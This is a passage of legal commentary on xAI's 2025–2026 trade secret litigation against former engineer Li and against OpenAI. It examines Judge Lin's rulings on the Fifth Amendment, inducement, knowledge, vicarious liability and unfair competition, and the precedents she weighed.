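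Li's lawyers argued that compliance would force him to admit possessing and moving stolen data. They said xAI's requests were an effort to give law enforcement a "link in the chain" of proof. Li invoked the Fifth Amendment against many of the requests, especially those asking him to identify devices, accounts or people that might have received xAI's data. The question about recipients mattered most to any claim against OpenAI. The FBI searches also created a practical problem, since his lawyer told Lin that parts of the order could require access to electronics Li no longer had.

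Lin had anticipated the objection in the restraining order. She saw no apparent Fifth Amendment problem in the bans on using the files, destroying evidence or working on generative AI for a competitor, presumably because Li could obey them without disclosing anything. For the parts that required him to hand things over or answer questions, she gave him one day to identify what he refused to do and gave both sides until 8 September to file their arguments.

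Lin ruled on 9 September that Li had to attend the deposition and respond to xAI's requests, but could invoke the Fifth Amendment only question by question, so that she could judge each refusal separately. She also allowed xAI to start seeking evidence from third parties "without further delay". Li's privilege did not cover records that other people or companies held, so xAI could seek those despite his silence. Tishler's account of the ruling leaves open whether Li still had to surrender his devices and passwords.

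In a civil trial, unlike in a criminal one, the judge or jury may infer from a defendant's silence that an honest answer would have hurt him. xAI could ask for that inference against Li. It would have a much harder time using his silence against OpenAI, which had never employed him and had not refused to answer anything.

### The state of the two matters in late 2026

Lin originally set a hearing for 7 October 2025 on a preliminary injunction, which would replace the restraining order until trial. Tishler wrote in October that the hearing would be on 2 December. The restraining order let the two sides postpone the hearing by agreement only if they also agreed to extend the order, so Li probably remained bound by it through the autumn.

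The 9 September ruling is the last known decision in the case, and the December hearing is the last known date on its calendar. No known report describes what happened at that hearing or mentions an injunction, a stay (a pause in the civil case while the criminal matter proceeds), an arbitration, a settlement or a criminal charge. On 25 February 2026, Belanger described the FBI investigation as still under way. On 15 June, Bloomberg Law mentioned the suit against Li only as the start of the fight between xAI and OpenAI. Parties can settle privately and prosecutors can keep an indictment under seal, so the lack of news is only weak evidence that nothing has happened.

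### Why the claim against Li is stronger

xAI's trade secret claim against Li doesn't depend on what happened to the files after he copied them. Li had signed a confidentiality agreement on his first day. If he uploaded the code to his own account in breach of it, he had already acquired it by improper means, and xAI has no need to show that he used the code or gave it to anyone. His alleged efforts to hide the upload are also good evidence that he knew it was wrong.

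Li could argue that he acquired the code properly, because xAI gave him access to it, and that merely keeping a copy is not misappropriation. xAI contends that it gave him access only for his work and that he had no legitimate reason to copy the code to his own storage. xAI probably has the better argument if the copying happened as it alleges, especially since Li allegedly kept the files after certifying that he had returned everything.

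Even if Li won that argument, four other counts would remain. Two are for breach of contract, one under the confidentiality agreement and the other under the termination certificate. The confidentiality agreement covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, whether or not it qualifies as a trade secret. The third is for fraud over the statements in the certificate. The fourth is under a California computer crime law that allows civil claims against people who take data without permission. All five counts concern Li's acts and promises, and xAI could win on any of them without showing that OpenAI received any files.

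OpenAI had signed neither document, and xAI could not show that OpenAI had copied anything. In its complaint against Li, xAI described only what OpenAI and other competitors "could" do with the files, such as save billions of dollars in research. This explained why xAI wanted a court to act quickly against Li, but a claim against OpenAI had to rest on something OpenAI had done, and Lin found in February that xAI's claim did not.

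A conviction of Li might help xAI against OpenAI less than Tishler expected in October 2025. She wrote then that a prosecution "could transform the OpenAI case", because a guilty verdict or plea would essentially establish that someone had stolen xAI's secrets. But Lin accepted xAI's allegations of theft for her ruling and still dismissed the claim. If the Ninth Circuit revives the suit, the evidence behind a conviction would help xAI more than the conviction itself, such as a forensic report tracing where the files went, or a plea in which Li said whether anyone had asked him for them.

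## Whether OpenAI encouraged the alleged theft

Whether anyone at OpenAI had asked for the code mattered much more in xAI's suit against the company than in its suit against Li. xAI's "primary theory", as Tishler calls it, was that OpenAI had encouraged employees of xAI to take its secrets. Li never worked at OpenAI, and Fraiture had apparently deleted the copied files before starting there, so xAI would have struggled to show that either of them had used its code at OpenAI. If OpenAI had asked for the code, xAI would not have needed to show this, because the wrong would have been complete once the engineers copied it.

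### Liability without touching the files

The DTSA counts inducement as an improper means, so a company that persuades an engineer to break a confidentiality agreement and then receives the files is clearly liable. xAI's case was harder because it had no facts showing that the files had reached OpenAI. Without such facts, a court could hold OpenAI liable only by treating the engineers' copying as OpenAI's own act.

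Courts can hold one person responsible for a wrong that they got another to commit. They can also do so under agency law, which treats an agent's acts as those of the person the agent works for, if the agent acts on that person's behalf and under their control. So if Li had copied the code for OpenAI and on its instructions, xAI could argue that OpenAI had acquired the code through him, even if the files never left his laptop.

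Lin seems to have accepted that a company could be liable for encouraging trade secret theft. On 30 January, she set out her tentative views in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), where she considered whether OpenAI had "directed or induced" the former employees to acquire, disclose or use the secrets. She treated this as direct liability, separate from an employer's liability for what its staff do. OpenAI's lawyers did not dispute the principle, but argued that xAI had not alleged the facts to support its claim. As a result, nobody in the case has tested how far the principle goes, for example whether a company is liable if it asks for files and the engineer copies them but never hands them over.

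### xAI's inference and Lin's answer

In its original complaint, xAI alleged that OpenAI had told Li, Fraiture and the finance executive to steal its secrets, paid them to do it "and/or otherwise encouraged" them. xAI made the allegation on information and belief, and the wording suggests it did not know which of these things OpenAI had done. OpenAI's lawyers, citing *Menzel v. Scholastic* (2018), pointed out that such allegations still need "factual information that makes the inference of culpability plausible".

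xAI tried to provide that basis by drawing an inference from the events of the summer. Eight people had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Chen, the recruiter, had dealt with both Li and Fraiture, and had messaged both of them on Signal. Both engineers had copied source code while they were arranging their moves, and OpenAI had offered both of them a lot of money. At the hearing on 3 February, xAI's lawyers argued that the "whole gestalt" of the allegations was enough when Lin considered them together, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2026). They also argued that they could show a "loose pattern", as reported in the Daily Journal's *Judge signals skepticism toward xAI trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026).

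In the February order, Lin acknowledged that several employees had taken confidential information at around the same time, and that two of them had been using an encrypted app to talk to the same recruiter. But "[w]ithout more", she wrote, this did not make it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged the alleged theft. She wrote that Li and Fraiture had moved source code to their own devices, but that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", according to the Daily Journal. Belanger reports that Lin found no allegation that OpenAI had encouraged Fraiture to take anything, apart from "the bare fact" that the same person had recruited him and Li.

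According to Courthouse News Service, Lin also rejected the "gestalt" argument, finding the facts inadequate both individually and collectively.

### The innocent explanations

Lin's approach goes back to *Twombly*, the 2007 Supreme Court decision that established the plausibility standard. Consumers had sued the regional telephone companies, alleging that the companies had agreed not to compete in one another's territories. The companies mostly had not competed there, but each could have decided on its own that expanding was unlikely to be profitable. Because their behavior was consistent with an agreement but didn't suggest one, the Court held that the consumers needed to allege more facts.

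Each of xAI's facts has the same weakness, since ordinary hiring could also explain it.

| What xAI alleged | If OpenAI encouraged theft | If OpenAI was only hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people left at around the same time | OpenAI was collecting people who knew xAI's secrets | OpenAI had jobs to fill and people wanted to leave xAI |
| Chen recruited both engineers | Chen asked both for code | One recruiter often handles many similar candidates |
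| Chen used Signal | OpenAI wanted to leave no record | Candidates want to hide a job search from their employer |
| Chen told Li about a link the day before the upload | The link gave Li somewhere to put the code | The link led to benefits paperwork |
| Both engineers copied code around the time of their job offers | OpenAI had asked for it | People who take files tend to do it just before they leave |
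| Chen wrote "nw!" hours after a download | Chen was thrilled to hear about the code | Chen meant "no worries", about something else |
| OpenAI offered large pay packages | The money was partly for the code | AI engineers are expensive |

The departures are the weakest of these facts. OpenAI said in its answer that people were leaving xAI because of Musk's management style, the punishing work schedule and doubts about the company's future. It added that many of the departures coincided with that summer's scandals over Grok, which had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". OpenAI has an obvious interest in this account, but it did not have to prove it on a motion to dismiss, because people often leave companies for such reasons.

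xAI has a somewhat better point about Signal, since the app can delete messages automatically and a recruiter could simply use email. Chen did use email for the formal paperwork, according to OpenAI, and xAI could later read Li's email. That might suggest there was nothing to hide. It might equally suggest that Chen kept the harmless material in email and the rest on Signal, so it doesn't settle much.

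The "nw!" message could have been the most important evidence in the case, but xAI did not say what Li had written to prompt it. In her January notice, Lin described it as a positive reaction to "an unknown statement by Li". If Li had just told Chen that he had xAI's code, then "no way!" followed by a job offer would look a lot like OpenAI rewarding a theft. But the message would be irrelevant if Li had only apologized for answering late, and Lin had no basis for concluding that he had mentioned the code.

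The timing of the copying is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it seems. An engineer who wants to take files will usually do so shortly before leaving, while he still has access and knows he is about to lose it. So one would expect Li and Fraiture to have copied the files in late July whether or not anyone at OpenAI had asked them to.

It is more striking that two engineers with the same recruiter allegedly copied source code within a week of each other. But the significance of this also depends on how often departing engineers take code, and on whether those going to OpenAI did it more than others. xAI doesn't appear to have compared the two groups, though it could have done so without OpenAI's help, because its security logs recorded file transfers and many of its people had left for other companies. If those people had taken nothing, the pattern among OpenAI's recruits would have been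 much more suspicious.

### The argument from pay

xAI alleged that OpenAI had enticed Li and Fraiture with "substantial compensation". Here xAI's own complaint supplied the innocent explanation. In it, as the lawyers noted in OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike Allegations* (2025), xAI said that it spent "immense" sums on leading AI researchers and had offered millions in cash and equity to these same two engineers. If xAI would pay that much for Li's honest work, a large offer from OpenAI is poor evidence that it was paying for stolen code.

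OpenAI's lawyers went further and argued that the court could infer that some of the pay was for trade secrets only if xAI alleged that OpenAI had paid the engineers more than they were worth to it without the secrets. Looking for such a premium is reasonable, but xAI would have had trouble finding one. It did not know what OpenAI paid comparable engineers, and even an unusually high offer might only show that OpenAI was determined to outbid its competitors.

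The lawyers' test is also too narrow, because OpenAI could have induced Li to take the code by offering him a job at the normal salary only if he did. So the terms and timing of an offer matter more than its size. A bonus due before Li's first day, or an offer that rose sharply after 25 July, would have been harder to explain as ordinary hiring. xAI alleged something close to this when it said that OpenAI had "strung Li along" until he took the code, but it gave no facts to show that OpenAI knew about the code when it made the offer. Lin did not mention pay in her January notice, which suggests that she thought it added little.

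### The earlier rulings OpenAI relied on

OpenAI's lawyers cited three cases in which plaintiffs had made similar arguments against a competitor or a business partner of a former employee, and lost. Other judges in Lin's district had decided those cases, so she could consider their rulings but did not have to follow them. The accounts of the judges' reasoning below come from OpenAI's motion, in which its lawyers chose passages that helped their case.

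The closest case to xAI's is *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. v. Tarantino* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Gallagher, an insurance broker, sued four former employees and the competitor that had hired them, Alliant Insurance Services. It alleged that the employees had emailed large amounts of client information to their personal accounts and used it to win over clients and colleagues. About 50 clients and 15 employees allegedly moved to Alliant, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage.

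Gallagher gave "no specific facts" to support its claim that Alliant had told the employees to take the information. The judge reasoned that the employees "could well have taken the trade secrets" without Alliant's knowledge, even if Alliant had benefited. Gallagher also argued that the way Alliant paid its staff gave them an incentive to steal. The judge thought the pay arrangements looked rational on their face and would not infer from them that Alliant had told the employees to take the information. He granted the defendants' motion only in part, so some of Gallagher's suit survived.

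*Tarantino* helps OpenAI considerably, because Gallagher could point to clients who had moved, while xAI had no comparable sign that OpenAI had gained anything. But xAI could reasonably have distinguished the case. Brokers may profit personally when their clients follow them, so they have their own reasons to take a client list. An engineer has less obvious use for another company's entire code base, unless someone else wants it. Still, an engineer might take code as a reference or to get a fast start in a new job, without any encouragement.

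In *CleanFish v. Sims* (2020), Sims had left CleanFish to start a competing business. CleanFish alleged that a supplier had worked with him to misappropriate CleanFish's trade secrets, and had "continuously communicated" with him while he still worked at CleanFish. The judge held that this contact did not show the supplier knew about any misappropriation, because it had "an innocent explanation". OpenAI's lawyers compared the supplier's contact with Sims to Chen sending Li a link to recruiting documents.

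CleanFish lost on the question of knowledge, which is slightly different from encouragement. That probably makes the decision more useful to OpenAI, since a company can hardly encourage a theft without knowing that it is asking for something secret. If months of contact between two businesses are not enough to suggest knowledge, a few weeks of contact between a recruiter and a candidate are unlikely to suggest encouragement. However, there seems to have been no evidence in *CleanFish* like the "nw!" message, though that message was weak evidence.

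*Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023) has the most suspicious facts of the three. The plaintiff alleged that its employee had "repeatedly met" with a competitor's chief executive before resigning, and had "conspired" with the executive to steal its trade secrets. The judge rejected as "conclusory" the claim that the employee was the competitor's agent. A chief executive has much more authority to order a theft than a recruiter does, and a recruiter's job involves talking to people who might change jobs.

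But *Alert Enterprise* is less similar to xAI's case than OpenAI suggested. To establish agency, the plaintiff there had to show that the competitor controlled the employee. Lin considered whether OpenAI had "told or encouraged" the engineers to copy files, and a company can encourage someone it doesn't control. In principle, xAI could therefore lose on agency and still win on inducement. Lin cited no earlier decision on inducement in her January notice, but her point was simple enough not to need one.

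### Whether timing and secrecy should have been enough

There is a serious argument that Lin asked too much of xAI. People who arrange a theft rarely put the request in writing, and if they use an app that can delete messages, they may leave no trace of it. Dismissing a complaint because it lacks such evidence rewards them for being careful. The Ninth Circuit also gave plaintiffs some help in *Starr v. Baca* (2011), where it held that a complaint survives if both sides offer plausible explanations, and that a judge should dismiss only if the defendant's explanation is so convincing that the plaintiff's becomes implausible.

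Lin's June ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, later quoted a Ninth Circuit decision that is less generous to plaintiffs, *In re Century Aluminum* (2013). Under that decision, when only one of two explanations can be true, a plaintiff cannot rely on facts that fit both. It needs something more, such as "facts tending to exclude the possibility that the alternative explanation is true". The decision is not easy to reconcile with *Starr*, though *Starr* still requires the plaintiff's own explanation to be plausible.

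Lin probably reached the right result in February even by the standard of *Starr*. A hiring drive, one busy recruiter and two engineers who took files for their own reasons would account for almost all of xAI's facts, so those facts did not reinforce one another as independent clues would. Lin did not insist on a written order to steal. Circumstantial facts could have been enough if they had pointed to OpenAI, for example if Chen had asked Li which parts of the code he could bring, or if both engineers had copied the same obscure component shortly before OpenAI needed it. But xAI accused Li of taking everything, which does not suggest that anyone had told him what to look for.

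One more fact might have changed the outcome. Tishler's examples are a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential material and a job that depended on handing over secrets. Either would probably have been enough for the inducement claim, even without proof that OpenAI later used the code, because Lin analyzed inducement separately from use. Tishler seemed to treat use as necessary when she told Belanger that a plaintiff must show that the information "made it into the competitor's hands and was put to use", but that test is too strict for inducement.

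An instruction would have been simpler for xAI to rely on than a conditional offer, because it would show directly what OpenAI wanted. With a conditional offer, xAI would also have to show that OpenAI knew Li had the code, since a company can't reward a candidate for something it doesn't know he has done. In its second amended complaint, xAI tried to supply the missing encouragement by pointing to what OpenAI asked Li to present at his interview. Li's message just before Chen's "nw!" might have been better evidence, if it mentioned the code.

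## Whether OpenAI itself acquired or used the secrets

Even if OpenAI had not asked anyone for xAI's secrets, it could have been liable if it had itself acquired, disclosed or used them with the knowledge the law requires. In her January notice for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin quoted *Attia v. Google* (2020), a Ninth Circuit decision that lists acquisition, disclosure and use as separate kinds of misappropriation. She saw no facts making it plausible that OpenAI "itself directly" did any of them. In the February order she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026).

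A company acts only through people, so xAI's direct claim against OpenAI required the files or their contents to have passed from a former xAI employee to someone at OpenAI or into its systems, such as a manager's inbox or the company's shared code.

### Where the files went

Li allegedly moved xAI's code from his work laptop to a personal cloud account, and from there to his own laptop. xAI didn't trace it any further. The original complaint described the recruiter's link to a "cloud storage location" just before describing the upload, which gives the impression that the link led to the upload. But as OpenAI's lawyers pointed out, xAI never alleged that Li put the code in that location. A heading in the complaint accused OpenAI of poaching Li "to Access xAI Source Code", but a judge doesn't have to accept a heading as fact.

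Fraiture transferred files by AirDrop from an xAI laptop to a personal device, where he apparently deleted them before starting at OpenAI.

Lin's notice also identifies the people accused in some of xAI's vaguer allegations. Pham and Knight allegedly shared information with an unnamed third party, and Ruddarraju allegedly tried and failed to open an internal xAI document. Neither allegation shows that OpenAI obtained a trade secret, and Lin doubted that what Pham and Knight shared amounted to trade secrets at all.

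Hiring the finance executive did not by itself mean that OpenAI had acquired any secrets the executive knew. Otherwise, almost any senior hire from a competitor would be grounds for a lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers cited *Carl Zeiss Meditec v. Topcon* (2019), in which another judge in Lin's district held that hiring a competitor's knowledgeable former employees was "insufficient to demonstrate misappropriation".

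The closest link between xAI's code and OpenAI is Li's cloud account, which he had reportedly connected to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT could read the files there, some of the code may have passed through OpenAI's servers, and xAI could argue that OpenAI literally acquired it. xAI would still have to show that OpenAI had reason to know. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, according to OpenAI's answer. The company has about as much reason to know what one of them has connected as an email provider has to know what its customers attach.

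The code may still have reached OpenAI. xAI's security software recorded transfers from xAI's own laptops, so it would not have tracked the files after they reached a private account. OpenAI denies that Li sent it any code, and nobody has tested that denial. But xAI had to allege some fact suggesting that OpenAI received the code, and it had none.

"Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," Lin wrote in February, according to Courthouse News Service. Tishler traces this principle to *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court decision. An employee who learns a secret in the ordinary course of work acquires it properly, and still has it after leaving. OpenAI hardly needed the principle to defend itself against the claim that it had acquired or used the secrets itself, because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that the company possessed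 any of them.

### What a company has to know

Even if the code had reached OpenAI, xAI would have had to show what OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's lawyers took the rule from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Nav. Holdings, LLC v. Molavi* (2020), in which Judge Lucy Koh granted a motion to dismiss in part and denied it in part. The rule applies when a defendant gets a secret from someone other than its owner, which lawyers call indirect misappropriation. The defendant must have known, or had reason to know, two things:

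- that the information was a trade secret;
- that the person disclosing it had acquired it improperly, or was breaching a duty of confidentiality by disclosing it.

A company can know one of these things without knowing the other. A manager may realize that a competitor's design is secret but reasonably believe that the competitor has agreed to share it. Or the manager may know that a new employee has kept an old work document but think it is a handout the old employer gives to customers. Under the "reason to know" standard, a company can't escape liability by ignoring obvious signs.

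The defendant must have had this knowledge "before the use or disclosure". So a company that receives a secret innocently can become liable later, if the owner tells it what happened and it keeps using the information. Whatever xAI's earlier warning letters contained, OpenAI would have struggled to plead ignorance if it had kept using xAI's code after xAI sued. For that period, receipt or use was a larger gap in xAI's case than knowledge.

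OpenAI also relied on *Carr v. AutoNation, Inc. et al* (2018), a case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. James Carr, who ran a car-wrecking business in Placerville, California, wrote a plan in the 1990s for a national system that would match wrecked cars with the demand for used parts. He sent letters to about ten companies and individuals. AutoNation, then owned by Wayne Huizenga, asked for the plan and sent a man to tour wrecking yards with him. It then told Carr it wasn't interested and returned the plan when he asked. Almost 20 years later, an acquaintance told Carr about LKQ, a successful company in the same business. Huizenga and AutoNation had been among its founding backers.

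Carr argued that LKQ must have known the plan was stolen, because LKQ's founders had no experience in car wrecking and AutoNation had supported the company. Judge John Mendez dismissed the claim against LKQ, with leave to amend. Carr had not explained how LKQ got the plan, or how it would have known that AutoNation had no right to the plan. The plan was not marked confidential, and Carr had sent it without a nondisclosure agreement.

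Mendez applied California's trade secrets statute rather than the DTSA, but the knowledge requirement is much the same. In *Carr v. AutoNation, Inc* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on the more basic ground that Carr had no trade secret to misappropriate, because he had not taken reasonable steps to keep the plan secret. The judges called trade secret law "a two-way street", since owners are protected but are also expected to give notice that their information is secret. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

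xAI was in a much better position than Carr on secrecy. Its employees signed confidentiality agreements, and any engineer would recognize a competitor's entire code base as secret. If OpenAI had received the code, a court could probably have inferred the necessary knowledge from the files themselves. *Carr* is more useful to OpenAI on the other gap, because Carr, too, had a suspicious set of connections between two businesses and no account of how the secret passed from one to the other.

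Carr also tried to have AutoNation's knowledge treated as LKQ's. Mendez refused, partly because AutoNation was only an investor and customer. But he also cited *Droeger v. Welsh Sporting Goods* (1976), a Ninth Circuit decision, for the broader proposition that courts should not attribute an agent's knowledge of a secret to the company the agent works for. In xAI's case, if Chen, the recruiter, had known about Li's download and told nobody, OpenAI could have relied on Mendez's reading of *Droeger* to say that the company did not know. That reading seems too generous to a company whose recruiter is handling the hire in question, but Lin did not need to consider it because xAI had no facts showing that Chen knew.

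Chen's knowledge also would not have been enough to show that OpenAI itself acquired or used the secrets. If Li had told her that he had the code but she had never seen or received it, OpenAI might have known about a theft without acquiring anything.

In June, Lin found that xAI had still failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI "knowingly obtained or used" confidential information, as Moreno (2026) puts it in *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

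### A slide in an interview

Suppose an engineer from company A interviews for a job at company B and shows a slide of how A divides the training of a large model among its chips. The method is a trade secret. A has never published it, guards it carefully and saves a lot of money with it. Showing the slide breaches the engineer's confidentiality agreement.

Company B is not liable just because its interviewer saw the slide. If the slide has no marking and the engineer falsely says it comes from a conference talk, the interviewer may have no reason to doubt this. B has then received a trade secret without the knowledge required for liability. It would be different if the slide had "Company A: internal only" printed across the bottom, or if the engineer said, "We haven't told anyone outside about this." Either would suggest that the method is secret and that the engineer should not be showing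 it. If the interviewer then asks for a copy and passes it to B's training team, A has a strong claim for acquisition, and another for use if the team adopts the method.

The interviewer's expertise also matters, because a recruiter might not realize, as a specialist would, that a diagram shows something no company has published. xAI accused Li of disclosing secrets in an interview presentation. OpenAI's lawyers objected that xAI had not identified anyone who saw the presentation or explained whether they had the expertise to tell that it was confidential. Lin agreed in January that xAI had alleged no facts from which to infer OpenAI's knowledge.

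The lawyers also argued there was "no reason to think" OpenAI would know that a candidate was disclosing something without permission. This is less convincing as a general point, since OpenAI makes new hires promise not to bring in their previous employers' confidential information, presumably because it knows some of them might. Still, knowing that candidates sometimes disclose confidential information is different from having reason to know that a particular slide contains a stolen secret.

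### Allegations on information and belief

xAI made its most direct accusation, that OpenAI had acquired its secrets by improper means, in a single sentence "on information and belief". There is nothing improper about the phrase. Federal rules allow a lawyer to make an allegation that will probably have evidence behind it after further investigation or discovery, as long as the complaint identifies it as one of that kind. Otherwise companies could hardly ever sue over what happened inside a competitor. OpenAI overstated its case in its answer when it said that xAI, by using the phrase, was "conceding" that it had no evidence.

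A plaintiff who makes an allegation "on information and belief" must still give reasons for the belief. "On information and belief, company B acquired our code" leaves out who received the code, when and how. Suppose the code's owner adds that its former engineer's account sent a large file to an address at B on the night of the theft. The owner still can't be sure what was in the file, but a judge can see why it suspects B. xAI had no comparable facts to add.

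The law is somewhat more favorable to plaintiffs than OpenAI's motion suggests. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted allegations on information and belief when the defendant alone has the relevant facts, or when the plaintiff's belief rests on facts that make wrongdoing plausible. OpenAI's lawyers mentioned only the second situation. The first fits xAI well, since only OpenAI knows what is on its servers. But suspicion alone is not enough, because the complaint as a whole must still be plausible.

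OpenAI was also inconsistent about the allegations xAI made "on information and belief". Its lawyers said that xAI seemed to use the phrase whenever it made unsupported accusations against OpenAI. Yet xAI also used it to allege that Fraiture had deleted the code while on garden leave, and the lawyers relied on that allegation, writing that xAI "agrees" the secrets were gone before the new job began. OpenAI's answer also said that xAI had not alleged, "even on information and belief", any evidence that former employees disclosed confidential information to OpenAI. xAI had in fact alleged on information and belief that Li did so in the interview, and OpenAI quoted that allegation in the motion it filed the same day as its answer.

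### The unfair competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, among others. A practice is unlawful if it violates another law, and xAI's original complaint relied solely on OpenAI's alleged violation of the DTSA. The amended complaint also alleged that OpenAI's conduct was unfair because it harmed competition. xAI had less to gain from its state claim than from its federal one, since the Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions and restitution (the return of money or property) but not damages.

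According to the Daily Journal, Lin dismissed the claim in February because it relied on misappropriation allegations she had already found inadequate. Without a plausibly alleged DTSA violation, xAI had no basis for the "unlawful" theory. The "unfair" theory had the same weakness, because the alleged harm to competition depended on OpenAI having used xAI's secrets.

OpenAI argued that the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act (CUTSA) displaces the claim. Under the test OpenAI took from *Alert Enterprise*, a state claim survives only if it would still be "viable after removing the trade secret facts". Both of xAI's original state claims appear to fail that test. OpenAI also cited *Albert's Organics v. Holzman* (2020), in which a judge applied displacement to an unfair competition claim based on "trade secrets and confidential information". On that approach, xAI could not save its claim by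 calling the information confidential instead of a trade secret.

If the unfair competition claim was dismissed on the ground the Daily Journal reported, xAI could revive it by pleading a plausible DTSA claim. But if CUTSA displaces the unfair competition claim, that claim fails even if xAI can prove that OpenAI stole its trade secrets. CUTSA is a state statute, so it cannot displace the federal DTSA claim.

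Lin had leaned toward displacement in her January notice. By then xAI had argued that OpenAI's poaching of its employees also harmed competition. She answered that xAI had described the poaching only as a way of getting its secrets and had given no other reason why it was anticompetitive. xAI might have had such a reason if, for example, OpenAI had hired the engineers and given them no work, to keep them from improving Grok. The Daily Journal gives Lin's reasoning on this claim in only one sentence, so she may have relied on displacement in the final order as well.

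## Whether OpenAI answers for what its employees did

Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong itself, it could have been vicariously liable for what its employees did in the course of their work, a rule also called *respondeat superior* ("let the superior answer"). If a delivery driver speeds on the way to a customer and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company without showing that anyone there told the driver to speed. The usual justification is that the company profits from the deliveries and chooses who makes them, so it should bear the risks.

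Under this theory, xAI would have needed to show only that an engineer knowingly used its code in his work at OpenAI, not what OpenAI's managers knew or wanted. An engineer who had copied the code himself could hardly deny knowing where it came from.

An employer is vicariously liable for what a person did only if the person was its employee at the time and acted as part of the job. xAI had trouble with both conditions. Li and Fraiture were still working for xAI when they allegedly copied the code in July 2025, so OpenAI could be vicariously liable only for something they did after joining it.

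Lin had already applied these conditions to trade secrets in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*, a ruling she quoted in her January notice for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Under that ruling, a company is not liable for a theft by someone it later hires, even if the thief meant to benefit it, "absent an allegation the future employer subsequently used the trade secrets" or that the thief used them after starting work. The thief's use must fall within the scope of the job and be at least partly for the employer's benefit, but it can meet that test "though the employer may forbid it". OpenAI's rule that new hires must promise not to bring in confidential information would therefore not have protected it if one of them had broken that promise in order to finish a project faster.

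### Li, Fraiture and the others

Li accepted OpenAI's job offer but never became an employee, so OpenAI could not be vicariously liable for anything he did. The interview presentation that xAI alleged does not support vicarious liability either, because Li would have given it as a candidate.

Fraiture did join OpenAI, in a role that Lin described as similar to his old one. But she did not think his alleged copying of files about a month earlier was enough to make it plausible that he had used them there.

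Her notice did not mention that Fraiture had allegedly deleted the code. OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) had treated the deletion as ruling out any use, which goes too far, because an engineer who has studied code may be able to reproduce its method from memory even after deleting the file. But xAI still had to give some reason to think Fraiture had done this, such as a project at OpenAI that seemed to draw on xAI's methods. The similarity of the two jobs was a weak reason, since people usually change jobs within their own field.

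xAI made a more ambitious argument about the finance executive, who allegedly had no experience with AI data centers before joining xAI. If everything the executive knew about them came from xAI, then any work on them at OpenAI would seem to depend on xAI's knowledge. Lin rejected this inference too, as Belanger reports. Three months at xAI could teach someone a good deal that is common knowledge in the industry, and xAI doesn't own that. Belanger suggests that it might have helped xAI to show that OpenAI's data center strategy suddenly resembled its own after the executive arrived.

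Ruddarraju's failed attempt to open an xAI document at least met the timing condition, but it gave him no secret to use. Pham and Knight allegedly shared information with a third party, but Lin could not infer that they did so as part of their jobs or to benefit OpenAI.

Lin rejected the vicarious liability claim on the same basis in February. According to the Daily Journal, she found that the employees did not yet work for OpenAI at the time of the alleged misappropriation, and that nothing indicated they had used the secrets after they started there.

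### Why Lin required use

Lin also had a policy reason for requiring use. Without that requirement, she wrote in January, a company would "automatically face potential trade secret liability" whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files from an old job, even if the company knew nothing about the files and the employee never opened them again. She called that "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession". She gave much the same reason in the February order, according to Courthouse News Service.

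The threat of liability might make companies more careful about whom they hire. OpenAI can ask recruits whether they still have an old employer's files, and have someone check their work devices. But it can't undo a copy that an engineer made a month before arriving, and it has no right to search private laptops and cloud accounts for one. Because vicarious liability doesn't depend on fault, a company that screened its recruits thoroughly and found nothing would be just as liable as one that never asked. Lin's rule seems better to me than vicarious liability, but it makes cases hard to bring when the plaintiff can't see the secrets being used.

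Lin limited her reasoning to cases with neither "knowledge beforehand" of the taking nor "ratification afterwards". A company ratifies an act when it learns what someone did for its benefit and adopts it, for example by continuing to build on code it now knows an employee stole. By September 2025 at the latest, OpenAI knew what xAI accused Fraiture of. Keeping him on after that would not by itself be ratification, since a company can employ someone without approving of everything he did before he arrived.

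### What the restraining order cost xAI

xAI's early success against Li made its case against OpenAI harder. The restraining order kept him out of generative AI work at competitors, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Tishler calls the order "unquestionably a short-term win" for xAI. But because Li never started, she points out, xAI lost any basis for saying that he had put its code to use at OpenAI. She advises lawyers to keep this in mind when they decide in what order to seek relief.

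xAI seems to have had no better option. If it had let Li start the job, its code might have spread through a competitor, and OpenAI could later have argued that xAI had not taken reasonable steps to protect it. Even then, xAI would have had no claim against OpenAI unless Li used the code there. The order therefore deprived xAI only of a possible claim, while reducing the risk that its code would be used.

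The order also did not affect xAI's other theories. If Li had sent OpenAI the code in July, or had copied it because a recruiter asked him to, the wrong would have been complete weeks before Lin signed anything.

### Inevitable disclosure

Engineers can return all their files and still remember the contents. Under the theory of inevitable disclosure, a court can act on that knowledge if the new job is similar enough, even if the engineer has the best intentions. OpenAI's lawyers said this was the "gist" of xAI's allegations about people who had only changed jobs.

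The best-known American case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which the federal appeals court in Chicago applied Illinois law. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its plans for the coming year. He took a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. The judges thought he could not make decisions about Gatorade without relying on his knowledge of PepsiCo's plans, and they upheld an injunction that kept him from starting the work for about five months. They also faulted him for not being candid with PepsiCo about leaving. xAI had similar complaints about Fraiture and the finance executive, which could have helped its case more in Illinois.

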